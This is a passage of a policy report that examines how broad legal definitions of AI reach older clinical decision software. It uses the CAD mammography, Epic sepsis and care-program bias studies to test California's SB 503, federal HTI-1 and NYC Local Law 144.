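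| Time from adoption | 30 years, or six from the FCC's 2015 order | 23 years | Four years, and four more for the US rule | 15 years |
| Remaining problem | Dialing from lists is mostly outside the definition | The exemption may lapse in 2027 | Some researchers must still check whether they need a license | Hospitals' other uses of scans may be covered |

The 2017 amendment to the Wassenaar controls worked best. It named the activities that governments wanted to protect and kept the controls on spyware, and no other correction did both as cleanly and quickly. Researchers and companies had explained in detail how the 2013 wording would affect them, and negotiators could use those explanations to rewrite it.

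A court can't rewrite a definition and has to choose between readings of the existing text. In *Duguid*, the Supreme Court could read the robocall law to cover nearly every phone or almost no modern dialing systems, and neither result matched what most people wanted from the law. Critics of New York City's law on hiring software have made the opposite complaint to the one about the FCC's order, that the law's definition is too easy to escape. Hospitals fared better in *Mosby* because the legislature had already written an exclusion, and the judges only had to decide how far it went.

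Among regulators, the FCC did the most harm and the Commerce Department the least. The FCC gave an unclear statute its widest meaning, and businesses had to follow that reading for three years before a court set it aside. The Commerce Department published its interpretation as a proposal, asked whether it would hurt legitimate research, and dropped the text when people said it would. The draft was as broad as the FCC's reading, but it did less harm because nobody had to obey it while people were objecting.

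Periodic exemptions are precise, and the Copyright Office bases them on detailed evidence, but the people who need them have to keep proving that need. Repairers won in 2021 and 2024, and in court in 2026, and they now have to submit their evidence again. Large manufacturers can more easily afford to object every three years than small repair shops can afford to respond.

Legislatures can also amend their own laws. Congress removed some medical software from the device definition in 2016, and Colorado replaced its AI act before the original took effect, which spared clinics the cost of complying with rules that were about to change. Illinois took 16 years to amend its biometric act, and by then many companies had already settled lawsuits.

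We can't tell from these four cases how often broad definitions cause trouble. The cases are well known because they went wrong, and much of the commentary on the robocall and biometric cases comes from law firms that defend companies. Other broad definitions have probably caused little trouble because nobody had a reason to enforce them against anyone the laws weren't aimed at.

### Why private lawsuits matter

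Three features of the robocall and biometric acts made their definitions expensive for businesses. A private person can sue, the statute fixes a sum for each violation, and lawyers can combine thousands of small claims into one class action. These features give lawyers a reason to look for defendants at the edge of a definition, where businesses are least likely to have thought about compliance. A hospital is a good target for a suit over its medicine cabinet because it has money, a list of everyone who used the cabinet, and no consent forms.

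Texas has a biometric law much like the one in Illinois, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. Its best-known results are settlements of about $1.4 billion each with Meta in 2024 and Google in 2025. The Illinois act led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook, but plaintiffs there have also sued hospitals, restaurants and trucking companies. An attorney general with limited staff has little to gain from suing a clinic whose nurses scan their fingers.

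The AI laws that cover older diagnostic software mostly follow the Texas model.

| Law | Who enforces it | Can a patient or client sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | The state licensing agency | The act creates no right to sue |
| Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions | The attorney general | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | The attorney general and licensing agencies | The act creates no right to sue |
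| Texas HB 149 | The attorney general, and licensing agencies on the attorney general's recommendation | No, the act rules it out |
| California AB 1979, clinical rules | Mainly licensing boards | Not directly, but someone who lost money might use the state's unfair competition law |
| California AB 1979, chatbot rule | State and local authorities | Probably, under the state's medical privacy law |

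A wave of class actions like the one that followed the biometric act is therefore unlikely here. A psychologist in Chicago who uses a machine-learning depression screen could face a penalty from the state, but no lawyer can collect a fixed sum for every client who took the screen. In California, the strongest right to sue is under the chatbot rule, which doesn't cover older tools.

Private plaintiffs could still sue in other ways. In Illinois, breaking a safety law can count as evidence of negligence in a malpractice case, so a client who got a wrong result from a screening program might cite the therapy act. The client would have to prove an injury, which the biometric act does not require. In Maine, offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice, for which consumers can sue. Maine's rule targets companies that sell therapy, so a questionnaire that a psychologist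 scores should fall outside it.

Software that helps diagnose autism by analyzing video of a child's face might collect a scan of face geometry. The Illinois biometric act covers such scans and lets families sue over violations. The act excludes information collected from patients in a health care setting, which probably protects a psychologist who records the video in a clinic. The exclusion may be harder to rely on if parents record the video at home and send it straight to the software company.

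A drawback of state enforcement is that it produces fewer court rulings than private lawsuits do. The Supreme Court narrowed the robocall definition because Duguid sued Facebook, and Illinois hospitals got a ruling on medicine cabinets because Mosby sued Ingalls. If the Illinois licensing agency never penalizes anyone over a screening tool, no judge will have to decide whether a depression score "detects" a mental state. Psychologists could remain unsure for years, and careful ones would stop using tools that the state might never have objected to.

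The Wassenaar controls are a closer comparison than the robocall or biometric cases. Governments enforced them, penalties were possible but rare, and the harm came from people avoiding lawful work because their lawyers could not rule out a violation.

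## Should older diagnostic tools be covered anyway?

Older diagnostic tools should be covered if the legal duty fits the way these tools fail. Older software has missed illness, raised needless alarms and steered help away from Black patients. Researchers found these problems by measuring results, often years after hospitals had adopted the software. A law limited to chatbots would not have addressed any of these problems, but many of the duties in the broad AI laws would have done little about them either.

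### Mammography marks

CAD spread through American mammography clinics in the 2000s after Medicare began paying extra for it. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time.

At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after they adopted CAD, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 before and 4.20 after, a difference that chance could easily explain. For every 20,000 mammograms, that is about 600 more false alarms, 60 more biopsies and one more cancer found.

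The radiologists may still have been learning to use the marks. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) tested a more experienced group, comparing 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. CAD no longer led to extra false alarms, but it still brought no benefit. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without it. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was lower with CAD, possibly because they dismissed suspicious areas that the software had left unmarked.

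Neither study assigned women to CAD at random, so other differences could explain part of the results. CAD did better as a substitute for a second reader. In a trial of about 31,000 women in England, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) found that one reader with CAD caught 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it caught 199. Most American clinics, though, had no second reader to replace.

### A sepsis score and a care program

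Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, built a sepsis score into its software. The score was a logistic regression, like the toy example at the start, fitted to about 405,000 patient encounters. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

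Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the score missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, even though it flagged 18% of all stays. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. The score identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

Epic replied that a hospital has to tune the score before using it. Tuning can change the alert threshold, but it can't fix a weak ranking of patients. The Michigan researchers also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. They found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

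The third case is about fairness. Many health systems used software to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and easier appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one such product at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

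The software did not use race as an input. Its makers had trained it to predict next year's medical costs as a stand-in for need, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting the gap would have raised the Black share of automatically qualified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the maker to predict health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

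An accurate prediction can also mislead when it reflects the treatment patients received. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) describes a model for pneumonia patients that recommended sending those with asthma home. In its data, these patients died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Testers caught the error before anyone used the model on patients.

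### What newer evidence adds

These studies are now dated. Film mammograms have mostly disappeared from American clinics, and Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Newer results for the same kinds of tasks are mixed.

The strongest favorable evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a neural network scored each examination, sent the riskiest ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that the reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported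 mammography screening*, found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with no more false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

An American clinic can't assume these figures apply to it, because it probably uses one reader and may own a different product. The trial still shows that software for marking mammograms can help. The 1990s program and the Swedish one do similar jobs, but their results differ so much that a clinic needs evidence about the version it runs.

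Old methods can also work well. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied a regression-based warning score that Kaiser Permanente introduced in stages at 19 hospitals. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely before contacting the ward. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower in relative terms where the system was running. The nurses' work may have contributed as much to this result as the score did.

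Sepsis remains difficult to predict. Kamran and colleagues (2024) retested Epic's original sepsis score on 77,582 hospital stays. Its area under the curve was 0.87 over the whole stay but 0.62 counting only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the score did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent accuracy came from data showing that doctors already suspected an infection.

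### Which duties would have caught the failures?

The next table applies five kinds of rule to the three older failures. The entries are judgements, since none of these rules applied at the time.

| Rule | Mammography CAD | Epic sepsis score | Care-program algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-only law | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Telling patients about AI | No help | No help | Little help |
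| Letting clinicians overrule the software | Already in place | Already in place | Some help |
| Comparing results between racial groups | Only if errors differed between groups | Only if errors differed between groups | Yes, if the comparison used health and not cost |
| Checking accuracy on the clinic's own patients | Yes | Yes | Only if the check covered each group |

A patient who reads that her hospital uses AI for sepsis can't tell from this that the score misses two cases in three, and her doctor may not know either. Requiring a clinician to make the final decision also has limits, and radiologists using CAD always did so anyway. Doctors could override the care-program algorithm in some cases, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that this corrected only a small part of its bias.

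Testing the tools on local data would have helped most, and many hospitals skip it. Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of the 2,425 responding US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from the supplier of their medical records software, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

### A federal rule that covers paper

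Some rules are broad on purpose. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital and most clinics. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers "any automated or non-automated tool" that supports clinical decisions. The federal explanation of the rule lists flowcharts, formulas, calculators and screening tools alongside AI, so a PHQ-9 depression questionnaire is covered even on paper.

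The broad definition adds little work for clinics because the duties are modest. A clinic must not discriminate through its use of a tool. Since May 2025 it must also make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The PHQ-9's nine questions measure none of these, so a clinic can quickly rule it out in that search.

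The rule works best on tools like the 2007 calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean, which used race and ethnicity as inputs. Researchers published a version without those inputs in 2021. The rule works less well on the care-program algorithm, which had no racial inputs for a hospital to find, although the algorithm's effects could still have broken the general ban on discrimination.

### The label that Washington is removing

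The second federal rule, known as HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic patient record software. ONC (2024) published the rule in January 2024. It required certified products that supply predictive tools to give users 31 facts about each tool, such as its training data, known limits and measured performance. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. These duties began in January 2025.

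HTI-1 drew the line between old and new software more clearly than the inference definition does. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, describes predictive tools as those built on algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training or example data". That description covers a regression fitted to past patients, however few weights it has, but not an alarm with limits that a committee of doctors chose, and nobody has to decide whether the software "infers". The rule would have applied to Epic's sepsis score, but not to a standalone CAD program that a clinic bought from another company.

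ONC is now dropping the AI label. It published its follow-up rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026, and the rule takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14, but it still ends the AI label and the risk management duty, as proposed.

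Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the agency defended its proposal to remove the label by arguing that clinicians rarely opened it while treating patients, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who buy and check software.

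The commenters had the better argument. A purchasing committee can use a list of 31 facts, even if a nurse on a night shift can't. The agency's reliance on the anti-discrimination rule is also awkward, because a clinic can't look for inputs that measure race until it knows what goes into a tool. That rule is still in force, and hospitals will now have to get the information through their contracts.

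### Where California got its list

California defines a clinical decision support system by its output, which must be a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". The phrase almost certainly comes from the federal HTI-1 rule, which has the same five words in the same order. The April 2026 draft of the vetoed AB 2575 shows the link by joining those words to the other half of the federal definition, models that "derive relationships from training data". The draft also copied much of the federal list of facts, though it called for "qualitative" measures of performance instead of the quantitative ones in the federal rule.

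The two bills that became law, AB 1979 and SB 503, kept the five outputs but dropped the words about training data, relying instead on California's inference definition of AI. The status of a simple alarm is therefore less clear in California than it was under the federal rule. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, four days after the federal label disappears.

### What SB 503 requires

SB 503 addresses bias, and its supporters had old software in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025) names the California Black Health Network as the bill's sponsor. The analysis cites the birth calculator, the care-program algorithm, and scheduling software that double-booked poorer patients more often than others because it predicted they would miss appointments.

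GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) reproduces the signed text. Developers and deployers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of "biased impacts". For each such system, the developer must try to reduce the risk and must give clinics:

- a statement of intended uses and foreseeable risks
- summaries of the training data, with how well it represents different groups if that information exists
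- an account of how the developer tested performance and bias
- advice on using and monitoring the system

Clinics must monitor the systems regularly and take reasonable steps against bias. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use doesn't have to write separate documents if it already has the information.

Developers must supply the documents at the first sale or on request, whichever comes first. A clinic that bought its CAD program in 2012 can therefore ask for them in January if the developer is still in business. But the duty applies only to systems identified as risky, so a developer that has never looked for bias may conclude that it has nothing to document. Reed Smith expects clinics to welcome the documents because developers are generally unwilling to share them.

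The bill changed a great deal along the way.

| Version | Tools covered | What triggers the duties | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Any automated or non-automated decision tool | Inputs that measure a protected characteristic | Developers test for bias every three years |
| July 2025, with committee amendments | AI used for clinical decisions or for allocating resources | Foreseeable risk of biased impacts | Independent audits from 2030 |
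| Another 2025 version | The same | The same | Yearly reports from clinics, which the state publishes |
| Signed September 2026 | AI that aids decisions on diagnosis, treatment or timing of care | The same | None |

*California SB 503* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the last 2025 version of the bill. GovBuddy's summary still mentions yearly reports, but the signed text doesn't require any.

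The new trigger is an improvement because it can catch a tool that discriminates without using race as an input, but dropping "resource allocation" is a step back. A fact sheet from the Office of Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, who wrote the bill, cites the research by Obermeyer and colleagues. Yet a program that hands out extra nursing help could now fall outside the law, because choosing who gets it is arguably not a decision about diagnosis, treatment or timing. Insurers that use such software are not deployers under the law.

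### Can one patient suffer a "biased impact"?

SB 503 defines a biased impact as an adverse impact "on an individual based on their protected characteristics". In its veto request, ATA Action called this vague and potentially unenforceable. Discrimination law usually involves comparing how groups fare, but this definition seems to depend on whether one patient did worse, which happens for many reasons unrelated to bias.

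The objection is right that measuring a gap doesn't prove which patients it harmed. Suppose a sepsis score catches 60 of every 100 white patients with sepsis and 45 of every 100 Black patients with sepsis. The 15-point gap is easy to measure, but nobody can say which of the 55 Black patients the score missed would have been caught without the gap.

The definition's wording matters less for SB 503's main duties, which concern the risk that a system creates. Comparing error rates between groups is the natural way to look for that risk, and the developer's documents must cover the groups in the training data. A clinic that runs this comparison every year and acts on a large gap should have a good case that its efforts were reasonable. SB 503 creates no right to sue and sets no penalty of its own, though compliance is no defense to a discrimination claim under other laws. Legislators could remove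 the doubt by adding "or group" to the definition.

ATA Action also complained that nothing protects the trade secrets in developers' documents. The law mostly requires high-level summaries, which lowers the risk, but a confidentiality clause would have been easy to add.

### Does FDA review already do this?

Device makers argue that the FDA has already checked their products. For most of them, the FDA only compared the product with an older device, and the files may contain little about bias. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) read the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI-enabled devices and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, while 81.6% did not report their age. Companies may have given the FDA more than the summaries show, but clinics see only the summaries.

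FDA clearance also can't show how a product performs on a particular clinic's patients. The FDA never reviewed some of the scores in patient records, so clearance doesn't help with those.

The cost objection is stronger. The committee's analysis of AB 2575 quotes a coalition of doctors, hospitals and insurers who feared for "basic medication safety alerts" and "well-established clinical scoring tools". The bill would have made clinics tell staff about every covered tool and update the inventory each year. The University of California put its own cost at about $30 million a year, according to a fiscal analysis from the California Legislature. Most of that would have gone to getting details from suppliers about every system. A small clinic facing similar work for a free heart-risk formula might stop using it, and patients would lose a useful tool for no gain in safety.

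SB 503 avoids much of this burden by making the developer write the documents and by covering only systems with a foreseeable risk of bias. A clinic with 50 tools still has some work to do, and a small company that sells a single inexpensive score may decide that selling it in California isn't worth the effort. A developer can meet the documentation duty by following a recognized industry standard, where one exists, so the burden should fall if developers agree on one.

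Long use is a poor argument for an exemption. TechNet, a technology trade group, and two allies told the same committee that radiologists had used tumor-detecting models for more than a decade, with "huge benefits to society". For most of that time, the models in American clinics were the kind that Fenton, Lehman and their colleagues studied. The California Hospital Association's *CEO Message* likewise listed early sepsis detection among "proven" practices that AB 1979 and AB 2575 would limit. Some sepsis and warning scores have been proven, but the one Epic built into its records had not been.

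### When a law is too narrow

New York City made the opposite mistake. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The concern was scores and rankings, as it is with older diagnostic software, so the council wrote a broad definition. It covers any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a "simplified output", such as a score, and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. California's definition of "automated decision system" repeats most of this wording.

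The city agency that enforces the law then narrowed it. Under its 2023 rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. An employer who reads the score alongside a résumé and an interview can decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't easily check whether the employer is right.

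Enforcement began in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may be ignoring the rules. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reviewed 32 companies that the city agency had already checked and found at least 17 possible cases of noncompliance, where the agency had found one.

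A health law with the same test would exempt most older diagnostic software. Radiologists who use CAD also look at the image, and nurses who answer a sepsis alarm also look at the patient, so the score is never the only factor and may not be the most important one. Yet in Fenton's study, where radiologists still made the decisions, CAD's marks changed those decisions often enough to send hundreds more healthy women for further tests.
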